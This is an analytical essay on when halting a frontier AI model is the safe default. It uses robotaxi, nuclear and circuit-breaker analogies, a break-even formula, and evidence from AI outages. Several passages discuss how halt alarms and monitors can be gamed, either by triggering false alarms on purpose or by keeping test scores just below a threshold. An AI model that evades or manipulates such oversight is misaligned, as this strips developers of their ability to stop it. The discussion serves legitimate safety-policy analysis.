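# When Halting Frontier AI Is Not the Safe Default in a Crisis

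## When is a stopped system a safe system?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models. They sell access to businesses, governments and the public, use the models in their own research, and meanwhile train successors. Sometimes there is reason to think a model is dangerous, for instance because it may be helping criminals break into computer networks or acting outside the limits its developer set. The usual advice is to stop first and investigate afterwards.

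That advice matters most when nobody manages to decide anything. A crisis is a situation in which serious harm may follow within hours or days, before anyone can establish the facts. The people in charge may be out of reach, disagree with each other, or be waiting for a test result that arrives too late. The default is whatever happens if nobody reaches a decision in time. If a company has never chosen a default, the model keeps answering customers and the training run continues. A company can instead decide beforehand that the model goes offline at a set hour unless someone with authority orders otherwise.

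A halt is any stop to training, to use inside the company or to use by customers. A developer can pause a training run, the weeks or months of computation that adjust a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Customers don't notice the pause, and the developer can resume later from the saved weights. It can end use inside the company, where staff have models write code and run experiments, sometimes using models the public has never seen. It can suspend customer access, so that the model stops answering requests but stays intact on the company's machines. Or it can withdraw a model permanently, either at once or through a phase-out that gives users time to move to a substitute. A company can do any one of these without the others. Pausing a training run, for example, does nothing about a danger in the model that customers already have.

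### The case for halting

The argument for making a halt the default is that people who cannot yet tell whether halting would be a mistake have good reason to prefer the mistake they can undo. A developer that halts without good reason loses some days of revenue and research, then turns the model back on. A developer that carries on when it should have stopped may be unable to reverse the harm. If thieves have copied the weights, nobody can recall the copy, and if the model has helped somebody make a weapon, turning the model off does not remove the weapon.

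A halt also keeps the danger from growing while they find out. Copies of one program share its faults, so each further hour of use exposes more people to the same fault. On the night of 2 October 2023, another driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, then ran her over and dragged her about 20 feet. In its filing with the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, 2023), Cruise traced the dragging to its collision-detection software and estimated that all 950 units of that software had the defect. Cruise needed about three weeks to establish this by searching old driving data and running simulations, and its driverless cars stayed on the road during that time.

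If a system doesn't stop by default, people have to decide whether to stop it, and they may be slow to understand what has happened. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the night of the crash from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. Remote assistance contractors in Arizona had a video and audio connection within five seconds, but twenty minutes later Cruise still classed the event as a minor collision, and it took two hours to reclassify it as a major one. More than six hours passed before anyone stated unambiguously in the company's crisis channel that the car had moved with the woman underneath. The crisis team concentrated on press coverage, and the chief executive justified keeping the fleet in service by calling the collision an "extremely rare event". Koopman thinks standing the fleet down could have earned Cruise more credit with its regulators.

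An automatic halt does not require any of these people to understand the situation or set aside their commercial interest in it. It also puts the burden of proof on the company. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), issued on 24 October, barred Cruise from running its commercial driverless service on public roads until it showed that it had corrected the deficiencies. A default halt would have required that proof from the first night. This is a strong argument for halting a frontier model by default, because its developer may be just as slow to learn what the model has done.

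### What the case takes for granted

The argument relies on two conditions. The stopped system must stay harmless for as long as the inquiry takes, and there must be no urgent need for what it was doing.

A train can usually stop safely. If the brake pipe loses pressure, the brakes come on, the train stands on its track, signals keep other trains away, and the passengers arrive late. A twin-engine aircraft at cruising height can't stop safely, so if one engine fails, the crew has to reach a runway on the other. Engineers say a system is in a safe state when people can leave it as it is without it causing harm. A fail-safe system stops when something goes wrong, because being stopped is its safe state. A fail-operational system keeps a reduced function running after a fault, because stopping would be dangerous.

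Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) surveyed the literature on vehicle safety in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*. They found that many publications used terms such as "fail-operational" without defining them and that others gave overlapping definitions. Some writers expect a fail-operational system to keep its full function despite a fault, while others expect only enough function to reach a defined resting point. Some publications prefer the term "fail-degraded" for continued work at lower performance.

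Stolte and colleagues cite Kopetz, a writer on real-time computing, who holds that a safe state is a condition of the thing under control, not of the computer that controls it. Switching off an AI model therefore doesn't establish that the hospital or bank that relied on it is in a safe state. The survey also draws on nuclear engineering, where a component counts as fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and a stated situation. By that standard, the claim that a model fails safe is incomplete unless it specifies both.

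Switching off the same function can be safe in one setting and unsafe in another. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, gives the example of software that recognises its surroundings. Switching the software off is enough in a robot vacuum cleaner, but in a moving driverless vehicle a safe response might have to include slowing down gradually and sending warning signals. Pausing a training run and leaving it stored on disk seems much like switching off the vacuum cleaner, but cutting off customer access to a model that thousands of organisations use may not be as safe.

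### A reactor that had shut down

Fukushima Daiichi in Japan is the standard example of a system that stopped correctly and was still not safe. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) 2015 report on the accident, three of the nuclear plant's six reactors were running at full power when the earthquake struck on the afternoon of 11 March 2011. Sensors detected the ground motion and the reactors shut down automatically, as designed, so the nuclear chain reaction was under control.

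But the fuel still produced heat, because the radioactive material that had built up in it kept decaying. According to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, a reactor typically gives off about 7 percent of its earlier power immediately after shutdown, about 2 percent after an hour and 1 percent after a day. A reactor that had been running at 1,000 megawatts would therefore give off about 70 megawatts of heat just after it stopped. Cooling systems have to remove that heat, and most of those at Fukushima needed electricity to run or to be controlled.

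The earthquake cut the power lines to the site, and emergency diesel generators started as intended. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a wave with a run-up height of 14 to 15 metres came over seawalls designed for a tsunami of 5.5 metres, and the water reached the generators and electrical equipment. The reactors had cooling systems for use after a shutdown. The one in Unit 1 held enough water for eight hours, and those in Units 2 and 3 were designed to run for at least four, but their valves and controls also needed power. The cores of Units 1 to 3 overheated, the fuel melted, and radioactive material escaped. In *The Development of and Lessons from the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2013), the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, names the loss of power as the biggest reason for the loss of cooling.

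Shutting down still made the reactors safer. It cut their heat to roughly a fourteenth of its former level within moments, and a reactor still at full power would have been far worse off when the water arrived. The IAEA notes that the earthquake and tsunami affected four other nuclear plants on the same coast to varying degrees, and that all their operating reactors shut down safely. But shutting down did not make it safe to leave the plant unattended. The reactors were fail-safe with respect to the chain reaction, yet they needed fail-operational cooling for days afterwards, and the plant could provide it only while it had power.

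### Cars that stopped in the wrong place

Rules for automated driving require a car to stop when it can no longer cope, in what regulators and engineers call a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that, despite its name, the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, with no guarantee that the risk is minimal. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, describe it as the state with the least risk in the current situation, which may still be unsafe. They collected nearly 30 reasons why a car might stop in this way, from flash ice to a lost radio link, and found that European and American rules give almost no detail about what should happen next.

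A stopped car can cause harm by moving to a supposedly safer place, as the Cruise collision shows. By Koopman's timeline, the car came to rest 1.78 seconds after it hit the pedestrian, then set off again a twentieth of a second later to pull over out of the traffic. The software had classified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over, and had not registered that a person was under the car. The car dragged her at up to 7.7 miles an hour. The remote assistants connected when the manoeuvre was already under way. The car stopped after about 20 feet only because a spinning wheel triggered a degraded driving mode; otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. The California DMV wrote that the movement "may have caused" further injury, while Koopman has no doubt that it made her injuries much worse.

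The pull-over caused the harm at issue here, and a plain halt would have been safer. According to the NHTSA filing, Cruise's remedy was a software update that would have kept the car where it was. But the pull-over was meant to get the car out of the way. Cruise cars had repeatedly stopped in traffic and obstructed emergency crews in the months before, and Koopman suggests that the criticism may have pushed the company's engineers towards clearing the road quickly. He recommends that a car wait briefly after a collision until a remote assistant has looked at the scene.

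Two years later, another company's cars also ran into trouble while waiting for remote assistants. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30 percent of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes asks a person for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests for confirmation piled up faster than staff could answer them. Waymo had introduced the check "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut also took out mobile phone networks.

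After a public hearing in March 2026, San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) reported that more than 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes during the power cut, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 instances. Stopped cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. A commentator at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing one might mean moving another first. The total delay is unknown because Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic. It also declined to say how many remote operators it had for each car.

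Each of the 1,500 stops was a small example of a stalled decision. The car needed an answer from a person, didn't get one in time, and stood still by default. Standing still is a sensible default for one car on an ordinary evening, but it fails when the same event stops every car at once and overloads the staff who could release them, and an ambulance needs the cars to move. Waymo then carried out a more orderly halt by suspending the service, directing the cars to pull over and park, and bringing them back to its depots in waves.

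Kröger and Brettin relay a test from earlier work for whether such a stop is acceptable, and it also suits AI systems. The test considers how often the system stops, how risky the stopping place is, and how quickly someone can resolve the stop. The third criterion is a problem for any halt that begins because nobody could decide, since ending it also takes a decision, usually from the same people. European rules let a fully automated car leave its stop only after a check confirms that the cause has gone. A default halt can therefore last much longer than anyone intended.

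For frontier models, the two conditions may not hold in three situations, and in each of them someone has to weigh the harm of halting against the harm of continuing. First, organisations may depend on a deployed model, as past withdrawals have shown, and lose something they need on the day the developer suspends access. Second, rivals may continue after one developer halts, so that the halted model is stable enough but the danger that prompted the halt keeps growing elsewhere. Third, people who use a model to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them lose access at the same time as the attackers, or slightly earlier.

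## How can the harm of a halt be weighed against the harm of carrying on?

The comparison covers the time from when someone suspects a danger until the people in charge make a proper decision. Let p be the chance that the danger is real and strikes during that time if the system keeps running, and H the harm it then does. Let e be the share of that harm a halt would prevent, and S the harm the halt itself causes, for instance to people who lose a service they need. H and S must be in the same unit, such as money, lives or an agreed score.

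If the system keeps running, the expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) is p × H. A halt takes away p × e × H of this but adds S, and S falls due whether or not the danger was real. Halting therefore does less expected harm when p × e × H is greater than S. Rearranging this gives the break-even probability, the chance of danger at which both courses do equal harm:

p = S / (e × H)

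Suppose a halt would do 2 units of harm, the danger would do 1,000, and the halt would prevent half of the danger's harm. The break-even probability is 2 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 0.4%. The developer should halt if it thinks the danger is more likely than that to be real, so it can be right to halt over something it considers very unlikely. If the halt would prevent only a twentieth of the harm, the break-even probability rises to 4%. A developer who puts the danger at 1% should therefore halt in the first case and carry on in the second.

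A halt's effectiveness is low when the harm can still happen by other means. If several companies sell models with the same capability, a criminal who loses access to one can use another, and a stolen copy of the weights works as well as before. A halt of the wrong kind, such as a training pause when the danger comes from the deployed model, has zero effectiveness.

The harm of a halt is high when many people depend on the model, have no good substitute and get no warning. It is higher still if the halt removes protection the model was giving them. It also depends on how long the halt lasts. If the danger is equally likely to strike on any day and each day of the halt does the same harm, the length doesn't affect the comparison, because both sides grow in proportion. But the harm seldom grows so evenly. An office can postpone its work for an afternoon, whereas after a week it may be missing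 legal deadlines. A halt that was right on the first day can therefore be wrong by the tenth, so someone has to repeat the comparison in between.

### When most alarms are false

A default halt needs something to set it off, such as a monitoring program that flags suspicious use of the model. Any such alarm will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a real danger arises in 0.5% of weeks, the alarm catches 95% of real dangers, and it also fires in 2% of safe weeks. Over 100,000 weeks, which is far longer than any company will run a model but keeps the numbers whole, the result would be:

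| | Alarm fires | Alarm stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous weeks | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Safe weeks | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| Total | 2,465 | 97,535 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,465 alarms, 475 (about 19%) are real. Safe weeks are so much more common than dangerous ones that even an alarm that looks accurate on paper is wrong about four out of five times it goes off.

Halting is the better choice under the formula after such an alarm, because p is then 19%, far above the break-even probability of 0.4%. With H at 1,000 and e at 0.5, halting is right unless it would do more than about 96 units of harm, nearly fifty times the harm assumed above. Even with e at 0.05, halting is right as long as S stays below about 10.

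An alarm is also useful when it stays silent. Without one, a developer would face a 0.5% chance of danger every week. That is above the 0.4% threshold, so under the formula the developer would halt every week and never run the model. When a working alarm stays silent, the chance of danger drops to about 0.03%, and the developer can carry on.

The alarm would fire wrongly about once a year and correctly about once in four years. In these units, a year's halts would cause about 2.6 of harm and prevent about 124. But the staff would probably go through several unnecessary shutdowns, each with angry customers, before the first useful one, and they might well raise the alarm's threshold or disconnect it before then. A developer that wants to keep its default in place has to warn people about the false alarms in advance, and has strong reason to make each one short and limit the disruption.

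### What waiting is worth

The formula treats the decision as a single choice made with the information at hand. But a developer that waits may learn something, and that information is worth more if the developer can still act on it. Two papers of 1974 worked this out for land use. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered projects that destroy a natural area. A planner who leaves the land alone this year can still build next year, but building cannot be undone. If the planner expects to learn more about what the land is worth, leaving it alone therefore has a value beyond its expected benefits. Economists call this quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally involve some restriction of the activity.

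Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk.

Publishing a model's weights is a similar decision, since nobody can take them back. Suppose publication would bring 10 units of benefit if the model is harmless, which has a 70% chance, and do 20 units of harm if it is dangerous. The expected benefit is 7 and the expected harm is 6, so publishing looks worthwhile, with an expected gain of 1. Now suppose a test would settle the question in a month, and the delay would lose 1 unit. The developer would then publish only if the model is harmless, and its expected gain would be 7 less 1, which is 6. That is 5 units more than it would expect from publishing at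 once.

People seem to follow this logic to some degree when the problem is simple. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) tested in a laboratory whether people avoid committing themselves when they expect more information, and reported strong support for Henry's result.

The gain from waiting depends entirely on the test. If the month brings no new information, the developer loses 1 to the delay and then faces the same gamble, with an expected gain of 1, for a net expected gain of zero. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, likewise explains that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. A halt is therefore worth much less if nobody investigates during it than if a team is working on the question.

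Some information also comes only from going ahead. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, gives the example of releasing genetically modified organisms, and shows that the argument for waiting can disappear when only an irreversible commitment produces new knowledge. A frontier model is a mixed case because its developer can search old records and test the model in isolation while customers have no access, but will not learn how people would have used it.

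A halt can have irreversible effects too. A patient may get treatment too late, or attackers may break into a network that the model would have helped to secure. In the publishing example, waiting stops being the better choice once the harm from delay exceeds 6. Viscusi (1985) analysed the general problem in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*. The chance that a policy cannot be scaled down later is a reason to start small, and the chance that it cannot be scaled up later is a reason to start big. When both are possible, the net effect can favour either a smaller or a larger start.

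Irreversibility alone doesn't settle whether a developer should halt. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* offers a more useful test, which is whether new information is worth more to someone who has more flexibility. If it is, the case for keeping options open holds. A short suspension usually passes this test, because the developer can restart the model or withdraw it once the results are in. A long one may fail if customers have meanwhile dismantled what they had built on the model, because restarting it won't restore what they lost. Reversibility is a matter of degree, as the online essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* puts it, and a halt that is easy to undo at first can become harder to undo every day.

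### When people know what sets off the halt

So far p, e and S have been facts about the world that the developer tries to estimate. Once people know what triggers an automatic halt, they can change all three.

Someone may set off the alarm on purpose. If it reacts to requests for help with a nerve agent, anyone with an account can trigger it by sending such requests. Suppose this raises the rate of false alarms from 2% of safe weeks to 20%. Only about 2% of alarms are then real, and the developer faces about ten pointless halts a year. Halting on each alarm is still right if e is 0.5, but no longer if e is 0.05. An attacker can also choose the timing. A group planning to break into hospital networks could trigger a halt the night before, so that the hospitals' security staff lose their best tool. S may therefore be highest when someone has caused the alarm deliberately.

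People may also hurry to act before the halt comes. Stock exchanges have the longest experience with this, because many use circuit breakers, rules that stop trading when prices move too far. In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, Subrahmanyam (1994) argued from a theoretical model that traders who fear being unable to trade during a halt will trade earlier, which can make prices swing more. Economists call this the magnet effect because the threshold seems to pull the price towards it. He also modelled a main market and a smaller one that halt together, and found that traders move to the smaller one before the halt.

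China ran into this problem within days of introducing a circuit breaker. Jian, Zhu and colleagues describe the events in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. The CSI 300, an index covering about 70% of the value of the Chinese stock market, had lost 45% between June and August 2015. The regulator responded with a rule, effective 1 January 2016, that would stop trading for 15 minutes if the index moved 5% from the previous day's close, and for the day if it moved 7%.

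On Monday 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the 5% threshold at 1:12 p.m. After the break, it fell further and hit 7% at 1:33. On Thursday 7 January, it had fallen 5% by 9:42 a.m., twelve minutes after the opening. It reached 7% about a minute after trading resumed, and the market closed for the day at 9:58. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. A spokesman said that "the negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect" (quoted in Lee and Shen, 2016, *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*).

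Jian and colleagues tested whether the rule sped up the selling, using second-by-second records of futures contracts on three share indices (contracts whose price follows the index). As the CSI 300 approached the 5% threshold, prices were no more likely to fall in the next minute than to rise, and ordinary volatility did not increase. But sudden price jumps became more likely. For each percentage point the index moved closer to the threshold, the chance of a jump in a given minute rose by about 1.2 percentage points in CSI 300 futures, against an average chance below 2%. The effect was also significant for one of the other two contracts but not for the third. Traders wanted to trade more while the supply of offers stayed the same. In an earlier period with a similar fall but no circuit breaker, the index's distance from the 5% level made no difference.

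This is decent evidence of a magnet effect, though four trading days is a very small sample. Jian and colleagues say no major economic news arrived that week. However, BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), a note from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, points out that a six-month ban on share sales by major shareholders was about to expire, which gave other investors a reason to sell first. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, blame the halts for delaying the market's adjustment to new information and adding to volatility. The rule probably made the fall worse, but shares might well have fallen sharply without it.

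The thresholds were also badly chosen. According to BOFIT, the rule would have stopped trading 20 times in the previous summer alone. Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated markets plunge*, a report on a Shanghai news site, cites a securities firm's count of 13 days in 2015 with moves of more than 5% and 11 with moves of more than 7%. By either count, investors could expect the rule to halt trading often. The two thresholds were also so close together that after the first halt, everyone knew a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day.

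American exchanges had made the same mistake in 1997. Their circuit breaker fired for the first time on 27 October of that year, after a fall of about 4.5%, and closed the market for the day less than half an hour after trading resumed. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), people in the industry believed that the low thresholds, their closeness to each other and the threat of closure may have added to the selling. The exchanges then raised the first threshold to 10%, which was too high to trigger a halt during a brief crash of about 9% in May 2010. Since 2012 the thresholds have been 7% and 13% for a 15-minute halt and 20% for closure. The S&P 500, the index the rule now uses, has fallen 7% within a day only 16 times since 1962.

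Four of those falls came in March 2020, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes. The Working Group, made up of exchanges and advisers from trading firms, found no magnet effect. It observed that the index kept falling after trading resumed, to as much as 12% below the previous close, but never reached the second threshold of 13%. That is some evidence about the second threshold but little about whether traders rushed to sell before the first. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the opening, so there was hardly any earlier trading to study.

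The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought prices had seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold for a halt, but cautioned that it was hard to know what would have happened without a threshold. By contrast, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, from the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, reports that traders held back just before the halts.

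Theorists have moved on from simply claiming that circuit breakers backfire to modelling when they do. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which volatility rises sharply near the threshold, and finds support for this in market data. Co-author Hui Chen told MIT Sloan that "the fear of an imminent trading halt causes some investors to sell aggressively." In the model, a circuit breaker can still leave investors better off overall if many of them are speculating irrationally, but worse off if they trade mainly to share risk.

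Milder rules may also provoke less of a rush. Chinese exchanges have long limited how far a single share's price can move in a day, without stopping trade in the whole market. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) examined all ordinary domestic shares on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges from 2000 to 2011 and found that trading calmed as prices approached these limits, especially when prices were falling.

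The comparison with AI is loose, since a model's users aren't competing to exit the way traders are. Still, someone who expects to lose access tonight, whether a criminal or an accountant, may do in an hour what would otherwise have taken a month. Staff who know that a certain test score stops their project have a reason to keep the score just below it. A developer can make this harder by halting on several independent signals instead of one. The Working Group gave a similar reason for using an index of 500 shares as the trigger, noting that a brief imbalance of orders can distort the price of a single product. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, finds that a halt tied to volatility produces a weaker magnet effect than one tied to price.

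Keeping the halt rule secret would also help, but hospitals and banks can prepare for a halt only if they know what would cause it. Publishing the rule lowers S for honest users but makes the alarm less reliable, because it also helps anyone who wants to cause a halt. A developer could tell customers how much notice they will get and what will replace the model, while keeping the exact threshold secret.

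### How far to trust the numbers

Most of the numbers in such a calculation are guesses, though some have better evidence behind them. A developer can find out how often its alarm fires in ordinary weeks, and can stage attacks to see how many the alarm catches. But no record exists from which to estimate how often a catastrophe threatens, so a figure such as 0.5% of weeks is a guess. *Global Environmental Risks* (1998) describes the same difficulty with climate change, noting that doctors can count how often a disease occurs but nobody can repeat a unique event often enough to measure its frequency.

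One approach is to vary the assumed rate of real dangers and see whether the decision changes. If real dangers were ten times rarer than assumed, about 2% of alarms would be real, and if they were ten times more common, about 71% would be. With a break-even probability of 0.4%, the developer should halt in both cases, so an error of this size in the assumed rate wouldn't change the decision. With a break-even probability of 4%, the developer should halt in the second case but not the first, so the decision depends on the assumed rate.

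If all the inputs are uncertain, the formula may not settle whether to halt. If S is between 1 and 10, H between 100 and 10,000, and e between 0.05 and 0.5, which are not especially wide ranges for an unprecedented event, the break-even probability could be anywhere from 0.02% to 200%. A figure above 100% means that halting is never worth it. The calculation is still useful for finding out what people disagree about. Two executives arguing over whether to halt may discover that they agree on the danger and differ only on whether a rival's model could do the same harm, which they can investigate.

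Very large values of H cause a different problem. Suppose the feared harm is a million units instead of a thousand. With S at 2 and e at 0.5, the break-even probability falls to 4 in a million, so almost any suspicion justifies a halt. With H large enough, the calculation would rule out ever turning the model on. Some people accept this conclusion for dangers that could kill a large part of humanity, and for such dangers it is reasonable to accept many false alarms. But a calculation that always favors a halt can't help anyone decide which weeks or which models call for one.

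The argument also tends to count catastrophe on only one side. If there is a chance q that a halt would itself contribute to a disaster on the same scale, for instance by removing a defence against it, then S contains a very large number too. If the two disasters are equally bad, their size cancels out, and the question is whether p × e is greater than q. With p at 1% and e at 0.05, the halt prevents a disaster once in 2,000 cases, so it would do more harm than good if it caused one more often than that. Both p × e and q would be very hard to estimate, but the size of H no longer decides the matter by itself.

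Even the precautionary principle, which people often cite in favour of halting, leaves room for comparing the two harms. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) quote the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason for postponing "cost-effective measures", so someone still has to work out what a measure costs.

Whoever makes these estimates usually has an interest in the answer. The developer knows best who uses its model and for what, but it loses revenue with every hour of a halt, so it has a reason to estimate the harm of a halt (S) high and the chance of disaster (p) low. In 2023 the head of Cruise called the collision in San Francisco extremely rare when he wanted to keep his cars on the road. A developer may also count its own lost sales as part of S, although much of that money goes to competitors and customers may be no worse off. Officials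 have a different bias, because the public will blame them for a disaster they could have stopped but may never notice the harm done by a halt. The research on circuit breakers also has a conflict of interest. The Working Group and the World Federation of Exchanges, which both concluded that the American halts had worked, represent the businesses that run them.

The people a halt would harm often know more than the developer about how bad the harm would be. A hospital knows roughly how long it can manage with paper forms, and it can say so before a crisis. If the developer claims that the hospital would be in trouble after two hours and the hospital says two days, they can test this by switching the service off on a quiet Sunday.

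## What happens to services and institutions when a model they depend on is switched off?

Few organisations have deliberately switched off a model to see what stops working, but economists have treated accidental failures of AI services as unplanned experiments. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) lists 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and cloud providers between January 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 709 were interruptions that affected software developers, lasted between one hour and a day, and occurred at the 17 listed companies that build large models. At least one of the 17 had such an interruption under way during about one hour in seven. These interruptions totalled more than 800 hours at OpenAI and more than 800 hours at Anthropic.

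An outage is a mild version of a halt, because users expect the service back the same day and another company's model is usually available in the meantime. Outage studies therefore probably understate the harm of a halt that comes without warning and lasts for weeks.

### Losing a tool for hours or days

Customer-support workers seem to cope well when they lose an AI assistant. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents as a software firm gave them, in stages, an assistant that followed their chats with customers and suggested replies. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour than those still waiting for it. The least experienced gained most, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. When the assistant broke down unexpectedly, agents still worked faster than they had before they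 used it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. Counting the whole 15% as the harm of a halt would therefore overestimate that harm.

Investors seem to react more visibly. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, found that trading in shares fell while ChatGPT was down, especially in companies that had just released news. A brief drop in trading isn't necessarily harmful, though, and some of these investors may have only delayed their trades.

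Wu's own, newer study looks at people who write software to profit from brief price differences between markets on Ethereum, a public blockchain (a shared record of transactions that anyone can inspect). The blockchain records when someone releases a new trading program and when an existing one trades, so Wu could follow both for about 9,000 accounts. On the day of an eight-hour interruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing a new program fell to 67% of its usual level. It was 82% the next day, 66% the day after, and 123% on the fourth day, which Wu interprets as the release of delayed work. Chance could explain the 82% and the 123%. Over the four days, releases were about 15% lower than usual, though the true drop could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 31%.

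Programs that were already running traded at 99% of the normal rate during outages. Wu points out that they have to react within milliseconds, while a request to a language model takes seconds, so no model takes part in the trading itself. The outages affected only the people writing new programs. After a halt, software that an organisation wrote using a model therefore keeps running, though repairs and improvements slow down, while software that sends requests to the model as it works stops at once. Wu cannot see which provider each trader used or who switched to another during an outage, so the effect on traders with only one provider may be larger than the average.

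Italy's data protection authority came closer to imposing a real halt when it blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023. It lifted the ban late that month, after OpenAI had responded to those concerns. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) uses public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain. It covers over 36,000 people during the four working days before the ban and the four after it began.

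Italy's ChatGPT ban had no significant effect on the overall quantity or quality of Italian developers' work, but they resolved fewer reported faults. The chance that a developer closed at least one on a given day fell by about a third, from a low base of 1.4%. Less experienced developers, meaning those with newer accounts, did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with faults they couldn't recognise, but they cannot rule out that it was a distraction. They cite a test in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions wrongly. Models have improved a lot since, so the study is a poor guide to what a developer would lose today.

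Italians could also get around the ban. Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot all stayed available. Searches for VPNs, which disguise a user's location, jumped within days, as did use of the anonymising network Tor. In the break-even formula, such workarounds lower both the harm of a halt (S) and its effectiveness (e), so a halt that users hardly notice may also do little to protect anyone.

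*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by Kreitmeir and Raschky, reported that Italian output fell by around 50% for two working days and then returned to normal. The 2024 version of the study replaced it and no longer contains the 50% estimate, so the figure is not reliable evidence that a halt is ruinous.

In all of these cases the losses were modest or short, but the people studied were support agents, investors and programmers, whose work can usually wait a day. None of the studies covers a hospital ward or an emergency call centre.

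### Skills that fade while the tool is working

A study of doctors gives more cause for concern. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four clinics in Poland introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*) compared only examinations done without the software, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

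If the whole difference came from exposure to the software, about 39 of those 648 patients went home with an adenoma that the doctors would have found a few months earlier, before that exposure. That is a much more serious loss than a late piece of trading software. But the study is observational, so the patient groups may have differed in ways that the researchers could not fully correct for. The clinics also became busier, and tired doctors may miss more. The software is a narrow image-recognition tool, so the result may not carry over to frontier models.

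The support agents got better at their job, and the doctors seem to have got worse. One possible reason is that the support assistant wrote good answers that agents could learn from and reuse, whereas the colonoscopy software did part of the looking for the doctor. Nobody has tested this explanation on the two groups. If it is right, the harm of a halt depends partly on the tool's design, and a hospital that expects its old performance back when the software is switched off may find that its doctors no longer reach it.

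### How the Pentagon removed Claude

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, spent much of 2026 removing Anthropic's frontier model, Claude, from its systems. In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company with a model approved for the military's classified networks, and in March 2026 Claude was still the only one there. Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Much of the military's use of Claude was through Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform that the Pentagon uses to organise intelligence.

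The department and the company disagreed over contract terms. Anthropic barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, gives the dates. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept the department's terms. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On the 27th, Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms from hostile countries, and gave the department six months to stop using its products.

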